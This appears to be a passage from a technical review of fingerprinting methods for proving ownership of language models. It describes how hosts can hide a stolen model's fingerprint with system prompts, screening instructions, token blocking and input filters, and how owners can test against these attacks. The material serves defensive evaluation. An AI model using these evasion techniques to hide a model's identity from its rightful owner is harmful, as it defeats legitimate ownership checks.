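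These scores don't show how close any run came to failing. In other tests, 100 queries were enough even after a host had trained the model further on French conversations or had GPT-5-mini paraphrase its replies. Gloaguen and colleagues don't report how detection varied with the number of queries for the system prompts. This gap is most interesting for the weather restriction, because their test counts each pair of neighbouring tokens only once, so a thousand identical refusals would provide little more evidence than one. Either the refusals varied or the models often answered anyway.

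French speakers pay for this robustness. GPT-5-mini scored 1,000 replies of each kind from 0 to 10.

| Model | French, original | French, fingerprinted | General questions, original | General questions, fingerprinted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.10 | 3.18 | 5.78 | 5.52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.47 | 5.12 | 6.62 | 6.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.90 | 4.82 | 6.86 | 6.64 |

The French scores fell by between 21% and 38%. Accuracy on FrenchBench, a set of French-language tests, dropped by one to three percentage points. Gloaguen and colleagues call the effect on utility minimal, but their examples suggest that users would notice it. Asked how to fix a leaking tap, the fingerprinted Llama-3.2-1B recommends "un little tube PVC". A weaker fingerprint, set by a smaller δ, does less damage, and 1,000 queries were enough to detect the fingerprint at every strength tested, down to δ = 0.5. But the main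 experiments all used δ = 4, so it is unclear whether a weaker fingerprint would also survive an instruction to answer in English.

The owner can choose another domain. Medicine and mathematics also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, although mathematics gave a weaker signal per query, and accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 61% to 56%. The owner must keep the choice secret, because a host that knew the domain could refuse every question in it. If the domain were French, this would seriously limit a general assistant but barely affect a service with no French-speaking customers.

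### The overconfidence dilemma

Chain & Hash and Implicit Fingerprint both depend on memorisation, and a memorised response that is firm enough to survive disturbance also stands out. Let m be the lead, in score, of the first fingerprint token over its strongest rival. If no other token matters, its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If a new system prompt raises a rival token's logit by more than the fingerprint token's lead, the rival becomes more likely than the fingerprint token. The fingerprint token must start with a probability above 99.7% to withstand a rise of 6 points, and above 99.99% to withstand 10.

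A host that runs the model can read these probabilities, and the filtering attack by Nasery and colleagues relies on them. In several of their printed examples, the attack suppresses only tokens with a probability above 90%, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points. An owner could keep the response below that threshold, but then any system prompt that raised a rival token by 2.2 points would displace it. The dilemma that Nasery and colleagues describe for fine-tuning therefore also applies to prompts. Chain & Hash fingerprints are conspicuous by design, because training continues until every response has a probability of at least 90%.

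| Fingerprint | Attack success rate, over single queries | Utility lost | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | 95% | Under 6% | The response anywhere in the output |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 100% | 5% to 10% | The whole response, or a close match |
| Domain watermark (healthcare) | 65% | 8% to 10% | Clear statistical evidence in one reply |

Chain & Hash was somewhat resistant to token blocking. Blocking only the most probable token often failed because the next few candidates were variants of the same word. The random padding in training had also taught the model to produce the response later in the reply. The successful version of the attack therefore blocked similar-looking words too, for up to 16 tokens.

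The host may lose little by using this attack. In one example, the fingerprint query is a question about what the thorny branches of a bougainvillea are for, and the secret response is the word "Every". The model normally begins a clumsy sentence with that word, but under the attack it gives a better answer, explaining that thorns protect the plant from herbivores.

Nasery and colleagues mention padding but not varied system prompts in their description of Chain & Hash, so they may have attacked a version trained without varied prompts. Training with them would probably not have stopped the attack, which uses the probabilities after the system prompt has had its effect. It might even make the fingerprint easier to detect, because a reply that stays the same whether or not the system prompt asks for pirate speech is unusual. A host could look for such replies by running each message under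 two prompts, though this would double the computation and nobody appears to have tried it.

The attack on a watermark works differently because a watermark involves no overconfident response. The host first has to learn which tokens are green. Nasery and colleagues started texts from common English words and compared the fingerprinted model's probabilities with those of another model that divides text into the same tokens. Tokens to which the fingerprinted model consistently gave higher probabilities were probably green, and the attack then lowered their scores during normal use.

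On a Llama-3.2-1B model with a healthcare watermark, this left 65% of single replies without clear evidence. The odds that the evidence in a typical reply arose by chance rose from about 1 in 100 billion to about 1 in 20. However, owners using this design don't judge single replies. If ten independent replies of similar length each have odds of 1 in 20, their combined odds are roughly 1 in 10 million. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could combine queries, and consider this design more secure than memorised pairs.

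The two teams disagree about whether the watermark leaks out of its domain, which matters because the attack learns from text outside that domain. Nasery and colleagues found clear traces in about 35% of texts that began with a common English word. Gloaguen and colleagues found none in 1,000 replies about code, medicine or general topics from a Qwen model with a mathematics watermark, even though they had left out the penalty meant to prevent leaks. The kind of text may explain the difference, since the recipe for a healthcare watermark uses English web pages, and a model that continues from a single English word may well write something similar. If so, a French fingerprint would be harder to learn from English text, but neither team tested that.

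The dilemma may be less severe for fingerprints that don't come from ordinary fine-tuning. FPEdit writes short prompt-response pairs directly into selected weights, which leaves the model assigning a lower probability to the response. Nasery and colleagues still suppressed about 90% of its responses, but lost more utility in doing so, around 10%. The dilemma arises only when the host can see or change token probabilities, so an owner has no reason to limit memorisation against a reseller that can only add a system prompt.

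### Other designs

Some owners leave the weights alone and search for a query that already draws a chosen response from their model and from no other. The usual search method changes one token of the query at a time to make that response more likely. Such queries tend to work only in the setting where the owner found them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, therefore search under several conditions at once. With N related models M and K chat formats t, they look for the string a that maximises

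(1/NK) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log p(r | q, a; Mᵢ, tⱼ)

Searching for a query that works in several chat formats applies the idea behind Chain & Hash's varied prompts to the query instead of the weights. On Llama 2 7B, adding chat formats to the search raised the share of successful queries from 78% to 90%. On Vicuna, a chat model trained from Llama, the share rose from 14% to 34%, although the search had used only the original model. Adding a pruned copy of the model to the search brought the shares to 98% on Llama 2 7B and 56% on Vicuna. These gains concern changed weights more than changed prompts, but they suggest that a query that works in several formats depends less on any one format's details.

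Queries found this way usually look like gibberish, so the host can easily filter them out. RoFL starts from random tokens and searches across several related models to withstand fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues used a small language model to measure how improbable each incoming message was and refused the most improbable ones. This blocked every RoFL query on Llama-3.2-1B without affecting ordinary users. Wang and colleagues try to avoid such filters by spreading the odd tokens over the cells of a table, where language models assign strange text a higher probability.

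*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (August 2026) describes a method that also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method searches for small changes to a question that make an improbable answer probable on the owner's model. The verifier needs only the final text of the reply. Because the set of possible answers is restricted, rewording should be less of a problem than it is for a long secret sentence, but a system prompt that leads the model to refuse the question would still defeat the check.

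CTCC trains a rule into the model instead of a list of queries. In the version that *CTCC* (2025) introduces, the secret response appears when a user's second message contradicts the first, for instance by mentioning three bottles of water after saying they dislike drinking it. The owner can write new contradictions after release, so a leaked query does little harm. The threat model covers fine-tuning, merging, pruning and filtered or reformatted inputs, but doesn't mention system prompts. The best evidence on those is the 2026 retest by Fu and colleagues, in which GRI stopped none of CTCC's responses. A contradiction in small talk contains no telltale word for the screening instruction to catch, but the result may not hold for system prompts that assign a persona or restrict the model to one subject.

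*iSeal* (2025) assumes that the host controls everything between the query and the reply. It places part of the fingerprint in a separate module outside the model, adds error correction and accepts replies that are only similar to the expected one. It reached a fingerprint success rate of 100% on 12 models against more than ten attacks, including manipulated outputs. Error correction should help if a system prompt changes some of the words in a reply, but it can't recover a reply that the model never begins, as happens when the system prompt restricts the model strictly enough to one subject.

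## How the owner's decision rule affects the outcome

A host can stop most of the fingerprint responses and still be caught, because the owner doesn't need all of them to identify the model. The owner decides what counts as a match in a single reply and how many matches are enough.

### What counts as a match

Nasery and colleagues describe three matching rules. The strictest accepts a reply only if it begins with the fingerprint response. A looser rule accepts the response anywhere in the reply, and the loosest requires only a keyword from the response.

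The table applies the three rules to four invented replies to the Chain & Hash question about a favourite cloud shape. The secret answer is "The answer is Iris".

| Model and reply (all invented) | At the start | Anywhere | Keyword "Iris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model, told to advertise: "Thank you for choosing SkyChat! The answer is Iris." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Marked model, told to talk like a pirate: "Arr, the answer be Iris, matey." | No | No | Yes |
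| Marked model, told to reason first: "I like cumulus best, because it looks like cotton." | No | No | No |
| Unrelated model: "I love clouds shaped like flowers, such as a rose or an iris." | No | No | Yes |

The first reply contains the whole secret answer, and only the strictest rule misses it. The last reply is a false positive from an unrelated model that matched by accident. Looser rules make false positives more likely, to a degree that depends on the secret answer. Searching for the Japanese word for hedgehog is fairly safe because English replies almost never contain it, but "Sure", one of the possible Chain & Hash responses, could appear in any long reply.

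Russinovich and colleagues use the strictest rule. If a model follows an instruction to begin with "ANSWER:", it fails their check even if the secret answer comes next. Searching the whole reply might therefore have found some of the fingerprints they count as lost in models trained without varied prompts.

Nasery and colleagues measured how much the decision rule matters when a host blocks the most probable tokens at the start of a reply. For Instructional Fingerprinting, every query failed when the verifier compared the opening tokens. When the verifier compared the opening text instead, 80% failed, since different tokens can spell the same text. With a keyword search, 38% failed. The keyword search's advantage shrank under their strongest attack, where it recognised 12.5% of the fingerprints.

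The owner can also vary the wording of the question. EditMF, for example, writes invented facts about novels into a model, and the owner can ask for a character's name in several ways. When Nasery and colleagues tried four wordings and required only one correct answer, the success rate of their best attack fell from 100% to about 70% on a Llama model, but only to about 95% on a Qwen model.

### Two correct answers out of ten

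Chain & Hash identifies a model if at least two of its ten questions draw the right response. If each response survives the host's system prompt with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of getting no correct answers and of getting exactly one. At p = 0.4 the probability of detection is 95%, so a host that stops 60% of the responses has only a 5% chance of escaping. The probability of detection falls to 62% at p = 0.2 and 26% at p = 0.1.

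The same formula gives the false positive rate if p is replaced by q, the probability that an unmarked model gives the expected answer by chance. Russinovich and colleagues set q at 1 in 1,000 and get a false positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. Before they added the fingerprints, the average probability of the expected answers was between about 1 in 80 million and 1 in 2,000, depending on the model and the type of question. Their q is higher than all of these averages, so it is a cautious estimate of the average probability.

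The calculation also assumes that the owner asks each question once and that accidental matches are independent, but the matches may not be independent. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that different models can give the same answers to some fingerprint prompts because they share training data or have similar designs. A system prompt can also cause accidental matches. If it makes an unmarked model open every reply with "Sure", the model will match any question whose secret answer is "Sure".

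The next table shows what happens if the owner requires one, two or three matches out of ten.

| Matches required | Detection at p = 0.4 | Detection at p = 0.2 | Detection at p = 0.1 | False positives at q = 0.001 | False positives at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89% | 65% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 95% | 62% | 26% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 230 |
| 3 | 83% | 32% | 7% | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8,800 |

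Suppose a looser matching rule raises q from 0.001 to 0.01. An owner who still required two matches and checked 1,000 unrelated services would expect about four false alarms. Requiring a third match would prevent most of them. Detection would then rise from 62% to 83% if the looser rule also raised p from 0.2 to 0.4, but would fall to 32% if p stayed at 0.2.

The GRI attack looks less effective when judged by the two-match rule than by the share of responses it removes. In the LoRA experiments by Wu and colleagues, the attack removed 57% of the working Chain & Hash responses. Of the 15 models, 12 passed the two-match test before the attack, and eight still passed under it. With full fine-tuning, all 15 passed under GRI.

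The combined attack also looks weaker by this measure. After Alpaca training, 13 of the fully fine-tuned models still passed. Adding the GRI prompt removed another 30 responses but didn't change that number. However, three of the passing models had exactly two correct answers, so losing one more in any of them would have made that model fail.

A result right at the threshold is weak evidence of robustness. When Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase a model's outputs, two of ten fingerprints survived, which they call sufficient for an ownership claim. But if each response has a 20% chance of surviving paraphrasing, about four in ten such tests would fail because fewer than two fingerprints would survive.

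### Thresholds that are too strict

*The Shape of Ownership* tested six fingerprints, each with its own decision rule, on three models under four system prompts, so each fingerprint faced 12 checks. The prompts asked the model to acknowledge the question, reason, advertise or think step by step. One of the fingerprints was the paper's own method, PROSE, which trains a model to organise the concluding sentence of its answers in one of several secret ways.

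| Fingerprint | Decision rule | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | At least 2 of 10 | 12 |
| CTCC | Threshold from the formula below | 12 |
| PROSE | Threshold of 22 in 100 | 12 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | At least 1 of 8 | 11 |
| Domain watermark (mathematics) | Statistical test | 9 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | A minimum number out of 1,024 | 1 |

Chain & Hash did well here even though the team embedded it with LoRA. However, none of the four prompts was as disruptive as the pirate or weather instructions, and each result comes from a single check.

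The PROSE threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a count of independent events is likely to stray above its average:

threshold = M · p₀ + √( (M/2) · ln(1/α) )

M is the number of queries, p₀ is the highest plausible rate of accidental matches, and α is the acceptable false positive rate. Tests on unmarked models gave a p₀ of 2.95%. With 100 queries and an α of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 2.95 + 18.58, which rounds up to 22 matches. Hoeffding's inequality keeps the false positive rate within α, but it requires more matches than necessary. An exact binomial calculation with the same numbers would require only ten.

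Gloaguen and colleagues use the same formula for Scalable Fingerprinting, but with p₀ set to one third, which gives a threshold of 341.3 + 59.5, or 401 matches out of 1,024. The one third presumably reflects how the method chooses an uncommon token from three candidates. It is far too high for their version of the test, in which the model has to reproduce a long reply exactly, because an unmarked model would rarely do that by accident. If it did so once in 1,000 queries, a threshold of six matches would give the same protection against false positives as 401 does under their assumption. With that threshold, some of the zeros that Scalable Fingerprinting scored under changed system prompts might have been passes.

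### One system prompt affects every question

The host places the same system prompt before all ten questions, so the fingerprint responses tend to appear or be suppressed together. The formula for two matches out of ten doesn't account for this, because it treats each question as an independent trial.

Suppose half of the prompts a host might choose leave 80% of fingerprint responses intact, and the other half leave none. The average survival rate is 40%, which gives a 95% chance of detection under the formula. But the owner would detect the model only about half the time, because detection depends almost entirely on which prompt the host chose.

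The average survival rate can be misleading, as in the LoRA results for Chain & Hash. Under GRI, the average was 24.7%. For that rate, the formula gives a 75% chance of detection, or about 11 of the 15 models, but only eight passed. Five models gave no correct answers, while one answered all ten correctly. Some of this spread existed before the attack because several models had weak fingerprints.

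Repeating a question doesn't reverse the system prompt's effect on the probability of the response. If the prompt has lowered that probability to 1 in 10,000, asking the question 1,000 times gives only about a 10% chance of seeing the response. Russinovich and colleagues treat a model as unmarked if it needs more than 1,000 trials, and some system prompts reached that limit when training had not included varied prompts. In the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, all five detection runs for Instructional Fingerprinting gave the same result in 20 of 24 combinations of model and system prompt, so running the check again seldom changed the result.

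Repetition also gives unmarked models more chances to match by accident. After training with varied prompts, the worst case for Chain & Hash without later fine-tuning was 21 trials. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental match, 21 passes through the ten questions raise the false positive rate from 0.0045% to 1.7%, and 270 passes, the worst case after fine-tuning, raise it to about 72%. The real risk is usually smaller, because accidental matches were much rarer than 1 in 1,000 on most of the models tested. The published false positive rate applies to one pass, so an owner who makes hundreds has to calculate a new one.

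Adding different questions works better. Assuming matches are independent, 100 questions with a threshold of four matches give a false positive rate of about 4 in a million at q = 0.001, and detection at p = 0.1 rises from 26% to 99%. Russinovich and colleagues found that training on 100 questions also made the fingerprint hold up better under changed system prompts, though each pass through the training data took longer. Extra questions don't help if the system prompt makes the model refuse all of them.

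### Adding up weak evidence with a z-test

To check for the word-choice fingerprint from Gloaguen and colleagues, the verifier counts the green tokens in all the replies together and computes

z = (ĝ − γ) / √( γ(1 − γ) / n )

where ĝ is the observed share of green tokens, γ is the share expected from an unmarked model, and n is the number of tokens counted. (The full version includes a small correction for tokens that follow the same previous token.) A z of 3.09 corresponds to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

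With γ at 25% and an observed share of 26%, the required number of tokens is

n = 3.09² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.01² ≈ 17,900

That is about 90 replies of 200 tokens. A difference that nobody could notice in one reply becomes strong evidence across 90.

However, if the model's true long-run share is 26%, 90 replies give only about an even chance of passing, because the observed share will fall below 26% about half the time. The table also lists how many replies the owner needs for a 95% chance of passing.

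| True share of green tokens | Tokens to reach the threshold on average | Replies of 200 tokens | Replies for a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 720 | 4 | 9 |
| 27% | 4,500 | 23 | 54 |
| 26% | 17,900 | 90 | 213 |
| 25.5% | 71,600 | 359 | 845 |

Halving the excess over 25% roughly quadruples the number of replies needed. These figures are minimums, because the test counts each pair of neighbouring tokens only once and common pairs recur in most replies.

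A system prompt affects all the replies with this test too, but the owner can make up for a weaker bias toward green tokens by using more text, as long as some bias remains. The false positive rate is also easier to defend than Chain & Hash's because it is based on the random division into green and red tokens, so the owner doesn't have to estimate how often unrelated models give a particular answer. Gloaguen and colleagues prove that the test is accurate for long, varied text.

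The owner can make the test much stricter without collecting many more replies. A false positive rate of 1 in a billion requires a z-score of about 6, which a model with a 26% share reaches after roughly 340 replies.

The test can still miss a marked model, as it did three times in *The Shape of Ownership*. All three failures were on Llama-3.2-3B, which passed under the reasoning prompt but failed under the other three. The fingerprint also failed on that model with no special system prompt when the team lowered the sampling temperature to 0.4 or always picked the most probable token. This fingerprint looks weak and close to the threshold, where small changes can decide the verdict. Using mathematics as the domain probably contributed to the failures.

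### What more queries cost

At the price Gloaguen and colleagues give, $0.20 for 1,000 replies, the 213 replies in the table cost about four cents. A bigger concern than the price is that the host may notice the check and start blocking the queries.

Repeating a fixed list of questions is easy to notice, since twenty-one passes through ten questions produce 210 requests with only ten different texts. A host could find these by counting duplicates. A public ownership claim reveals even more, because a Chain & Hash owner must present the questions, the response list and the hash function as proof. Any other host can then block those questions.

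Owners can reduce this exposure by preparing more queries than they need for one check. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* uses 20 fingerprints per protected model and suggests drawing a different subset from a reusable pool for each check. Using more fingerprints makes the result less variable but requires more queries. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which tests whether a service runs the model it advertises, draws its probes at random from a larger set of probes or their paraphrases. It also measures how the error rate changes with the number of probes, so a verifier can choose the smallest number that is reliable enough.

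*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that compares a service with a known model, using each natural-looking prompt only once. The test needs no planted secret, but the same precaution would suit an owner with many fingerprint queries.

An owner can test for the word-choice fingerprint with any question in the secret domain. But Nasery and colleagues warn that a host who sees many of these questions could learn the domain and block it. For example, a thousand French questions from one new account would stand out on a service whose customers mostly write in English. An owner who needs only 213 questions can spread them over several accounts and weeks.

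## How to test a fingerprint against changed system prompts

Before release, an owner can test whether a fingerprint survives changed system prompts by running the marked model as a host would. The owner sends the secret queries under many different system prompts and counts how often the fingerprint responses still appear. Ten queries on three model sizes, each with four versions of the weights and 100 system prompts, produce 12,000 replies, which cost $2.40 at $0.20 per thousand. Most of the expense is in training the extra models and measuring utility.

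### Fixing the rules before the first query

Before testing, the owner should write down the matching rule, the threshold, the query budget (including how often a query may be repeated), the sampling temperature and the maximum reply length. Otherwise, it is easy to look at the results and find some rule under which the fingerprint passes.

Testing a new similarity measure only on the cases the old one got wrong can make a worse measure look better, as the AdaptPrint experiments by Li and colleagues show. AdaptPrint compares a service's replies with those of candidate models, and it often failed to recognise Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5, whose replies are unusually long. A different measure, which doesn't penalise extra text, identified that model in 13 of 18 cases. But across all 12 target models, the new measure's accuracy was 32%, compared with 81% for the original.

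The limit on reply length can also determine the result. Nasery and colleagues usually allowed 24 tokens, so a long greeting could use up the limit before the secret response appeared. The owner should allow replies of normal length and save every reply in full, so that readers can see what happened when the secret response is missing.

### No system prompt, then product prompts

The first run uses no system prompt. Some chat formats, including Qwen2.5's, insert a default one when the owner supplies none, so the owner has to check what the model receives. If few secret responses appear in this run, the owner embedded the fingerprint too weakly and can learn little about the design from losses under other prompts. A second run with the training prompt s₀ shows how much the response depends on that prompt.

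The next prompts to test are ones like those real services use, because a host may suppress a fingerprint unintentionally. Li and colleagues took ten such prompts from public repositories. They were written for assistants that help with tasks such as coding, shopping and medical diagnosis, and were on average about eight times as long as the eight simpler prompts in the same test.

*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a public collection of chatbot prompts that would also suit this step. Its method identifies the software and hardware that run a model, and its accuracy stayed at about 99.7% under these prompts. However, the attacker in that experiment first extracts the service's hidden system prompt. A verifier with a list of secret queries normally has to work without that prompt, so the high accuracy doesn't indicate how well a trained fingerprint would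 perform.

A long prompt can affect replies through its instructions or its length. The company blog post *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT* describes an experiment that placed the instructions of two coding agents, which added 3,252 and 6,651 tokens, before one-word questions to two OpenAI models. It included a useful control, a run with 3,240 tokens of meaningless filler. A blog post about two models is weak evidence of how far such prompts shift a fingerprint, but the control is easy to copy. If filler alone stops the secret response, the wording of the product prompt isn't the cause.

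### Prompts that change the style, language or task

The tests by Russinovich and colleagues and by Gloaguen and colleagues use about a dozen different short prompts between them. Both sets include a pirate and a weather-only assistant, so most of what researchers know about restricted services comes from one subject, weather. The result should depend on the subject, since a weather service may refuse a secret question about planets that an astronomy tutor would answer normally. An owner should therefore try several subjects, including some that cover the secret queries, and several wordings of each instruction.

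Restricted services may also run a separate filter that rejects off-topic messages before they reach the model. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's off-topic filter on the fixed questions of three earlier identification methods, using the subjects of their 18 test services. It rejected 92% of the questions from LLMmap, 89% of those from MET and 62% of those from ZeroPrint, but only three of the 54 questions that AdaptPrint generated for the particular service. Such a filter can also reject fixed fingerprint queries. The owner should test the filter separately from the system prompt, because training the model to override its instructions doesn't stop the filter from rejecting a query.

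### Deliberate attacks

The owner should next test general anti-fingerprint instructions, such as the GRI prompt by Wu and colleagues. They should run that prompt's screening and reasoning instructions separately and together, and also run a neutral prompt of the same length. The results show whether to make the queries less conspicuous or to choose better-fitting responses and train the model more firmly to give them.

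The hardest system prompts should come from people who know how the fingerprinting method works but not which pairs the owner chose. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* grades attackers by how much they know. Its fingerprint is a set of prompts that make a model prefer one word over another. Attackers who had the secret prompts and word pairs could evade detection completely. Those who knew the method and its settings, but had to invent 300 word pairs of their own to practise on, were much worse at evading it. Those who knew only the general idea left nearly all the suspect models detectable. They all attacked by fine-tuning, but an owner can use the same grades for attackers who write system prompts.

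The attacking team receives the marked weights and a description of the method. It plants its own secret pairs in a copy, as firmly as the owner planted the real ones, and writes prompts to suppress them. It then submits the prompt that worked best on its copy, and the owner tests the real pairs once with that prompt. A real host would have to practise in the same way. The owner should also report how many prompts the team tried, since a prompt refined over 500 attempts is a harder test than a first draft.

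### Keeping the test prompts out of training

A fingerprint trained under many system prompts may work only under those prompts. The owner should therefore set the test prompts aside before training, and hold back whole kinds of prompt as well as individual wordings. Training a model to ignore a pirate persona probably also prepares it for a cowboy persona, but may not prepare it for an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured data format.

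AdaptPrint's comparison with ZeroPrint suggests that a fingerprinting method can score much higher when its references cover system prompts like those in the test. ZeroPrint, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) introduces, estimates how a model's replies change when its input changes slightly and compares the result with stored references. It ranked the correct model first in 48% of cases when the references came from one general system prompt, and in 78% when they came from the other test prompts. Part of the gain came from reducing the candidates from 27 models to 12, but the same reduction raised AdaptPrint's score only from 81% to 87%, so most of ZeroPrint's gain probably came from the additional system prompts. Neither method uses a secret trained into the model, but a fingerprint that does could be just as sensitive to the choice of system prompts.

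If the owner retrains the model because its fingerprint failed under one of the test prompts, that prompt has influenced the design, so a fair second test needs new prompts.

### Unmarked models under the same prompts

Testers should also run every system prompt on models without the fingerprint, since a prompt can make an unmarked model give the fingerprint's expected response by accident. The closest comparison is the original model before fingerprinting. Testing unrelated models shows whether the response is common elsewhere, and testing a model fingerprinted with the same method for another owner shows whether the check can tell owners apart.

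Ten secret queries are too few to estimate how rarely an unmarked model gives the expected response by chance. To show with 95% confidence that this happens on fewer than 1 in 1,000 queries, an owner needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a single match. The owner can make this practical by generating hundreds of decoy query-response pairs with the same procedure, never training any model on them, and counting how often unmarked models give the expected responses. Using decoys also keeps most of the real queries out of the logs of outside services.

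Testers should also check how often the marked model gives the secret response to ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues found that publicly released models with Instructional Fingerprinting did so for about 3% of ordinary queries. These responses could reveal the fingerprint to a guilty host, though they wouldn't lead to an innocent host being accused.

### What the prompt does to the service

A weather-only prompt may stop every secret response, but it also ruins a general assistant. The test therefore needs a utility score for each system prompt s:

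U(s) = accuracy under s / accuracy under a neutral prompt

Xu and colleagues list harmlessness among the properties of a good fingerprint, meaning that embedding it should not damage the model. U(s) instead measures the damage that the host does by hiding the fingerprint. Nasery and colleagues measure this damage with the average score on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, GSM8K for school mathematics, GPQA-Diamond for difficult science questions and TriviaQA for short facts.

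An owner can use the same four for system prompts, with some additions. A narrow service needs a second score on questions from its own field, because a prompt that limits the model to weather doesn't make it less useful to a weather service. Automatic grading can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written in pirate speech, so the grader should judge the meaning. For screening instructions, the owner should add harmless questions about codes, puzzles and fingerprints, which the model might now refuse. The owner should also report the number of extra tokens per reply, because long reasoning can cost the host more than fine-tuning would.

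The owner should decide in advance how much loss a host would accept. A limit of 10% would be reasonable for a general assistant, since most of the attacks by Nasery and colleagues caused smaller losses.

### Changed weights, larger models and agents

Hosts rarely run a model as they received it. The owner should repeat the prompt tests after ordinary fine-tuning and after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, because a fingerprint response that survives a new system prompt or a change to the model may not survive both together. For instance, the GRI prompt removed many more Chain & Hash responses after Alpaca training than before it.

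Russinovich and colleagues quantised their fingerprinted models to 8-bit precision and found that fingerprint strength usually fell by less than half a percentage point, and never by more than 2.5. They didn't break these results down by system prompt. Quantisation slightly changes every token's score, which hardly matters when the secret response has a large lead but could change which token the model picks when the system prompt has already removed most of that lead.

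They also trained three separately fingerprinted copies of each model and averaged the results. This is good practice because training depends heavily on chance, as their widely varying training times show. An owner should also publish the result for each copy, since the average can hide a weak result.

Most tests of trained fingerprints have used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Chain & Hash was also tried at 13 billion. Results from these sizes may not carry over to the much larger models that owners have most reason to protect. The owner should test the fingerprint on a model of the size it will release and on at least one smaller model, to see whether size affects the results.

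Nasery and colleagues leave out reasoning models and models that use tools. A reasoning model may produce the secret response in its private reasoning and then replace it in the final answer, which is all the verifier sees. The owner should save both the reasoning and the answer, but apply the matching rule only to the answer. Running the same queries with reasoning switched off, where possible, shows whether the reasoning removed the response.

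An agent, which can call tools and work through a task in several steps, may have a system prompt containing thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Its software may also rewrite the user's message before the model reads it, and the agent might answer a secret question by searching the web. A realistic test therefore runs the complete agent software and records every tool call, so the owner can tell whether the response was suppressed or the query never reached the model in its original form.

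### How many queries and prompts

Suppose that none of n queries draws the secret response. If each query had an independent probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result, a one-sided 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Queries, all without success | Highest success rate still compatible |
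|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Zero matches in ten queries is consistent with a true match rate of about 26%. At that rate, an owner who sent ten new queries and required two matches would still identify the model 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues' results for Instructional Fingerprinting are more convincing than any one of these tests because all 15 models scored zero.

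The bound treats the ten queries as a sample from a larger set that the owner could have used. If the owner has only those ten and the software always picks the most probable token, the outcome for that system prompt is zero, and the remaining uncertainty is about other prompts and other copies of the model.

Running more queries under each system prompt can't make up for testing too few prompts, because a system prompt affects every query run under it. If a fingerprint passes under 20 randomly chosen product prompts, the share of such prompts that it survives could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Raising that lower bound to 95% takes 59 passes without a failure. Russinovich and colleagues tested Chain & Hash under seven prompts that they chose to be disruptive. Even seven randomly drawn prompts would support a lower bound of only 65%.

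To compare two prompts, the owner should send the same queries under both and count the queries whose outcome changed. If eight secret responses disappear under the second prompt and one new one appears, equivalent prompts would produce a split at least this uneven in that direction about 2% of the time. Comparing query by query works better than comparing averages because some secret responses are stronger than others under any prompt.

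### An example of test results

The numbers in the next table are invented. The fingerprint has 100 secret queries, each paired with one of 20 short phrases that the reply must start with. The owner sends each query once and requires four matches.

| System prompts (all numbers invented) | Prompts tested | Mean share of responses that appeared | Prompts under which the owner identified the model | Most matches from an unmarked model | Mean utility kept |
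|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Product prompts | 20 | 81% | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Changed style or language | 20 | 37% | 14 | 5 | 93% |
| Restricted to one subject | 20 | 2% | 3 | 0 | 21% |
| General anti-fingerprint instructions | 20 | 58% | 17 | 1 | 95% |
| Written by a team that knows the method | 20 | 9% | 6 | 1 | 94% |

The fingerprint copes well with ordinary products. A host is unlikely to suppress it by accident, although 20 prompts leave some doubt.

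The unmarked model's five matches are a false alarm. One of the style prompts included an instruction to begin every reply with "Certainly", which is also the secret response to five of the queries. The owner should first replace such common openings with rarer phrases, then retrain the model and repeat the whole test.

Restricting the model to one subject suppresses the fingerprint under 17 of 20 prompts, but would leave a general assistant with only a fifth of its utility. This restriction matters mainly if the owner expects the thief to run a specialised service.

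The last row is the most worrying, because 14 prompts hid the model while leaving it almost as useful as before, and a host needs only one of them. The average result for product prompts estimates how often they hide the fingerprint by accident. To judge deliberate attacks, the owner should look at the prompt that the attacking team chose as its best. If that prompt left only two matches out of 100, the fingerprint can't yet withstand a determined attacker.

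An average would hide the prompts under which the fingerprint fails. Across the 100 changed prompts, 37% of the fingerprint responses appeared, far more than the 4% required to identify the model, but the owner identified it under only 60 of the prompts.

### What existing evaluations cover

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaFBench, a benchmark that several later papers have adopted. It contains 149 versions of seven base models with between 1.1 and 14 billion parameters. Some versions have changed weights, while others use general-purpose, role-playing or step-by-step system prompts, different sampling settings, or documents retrieved from a database. A fingerprinting method has to decide whether each version descends from each of 13 source models, for a total of 1,937 decisions.

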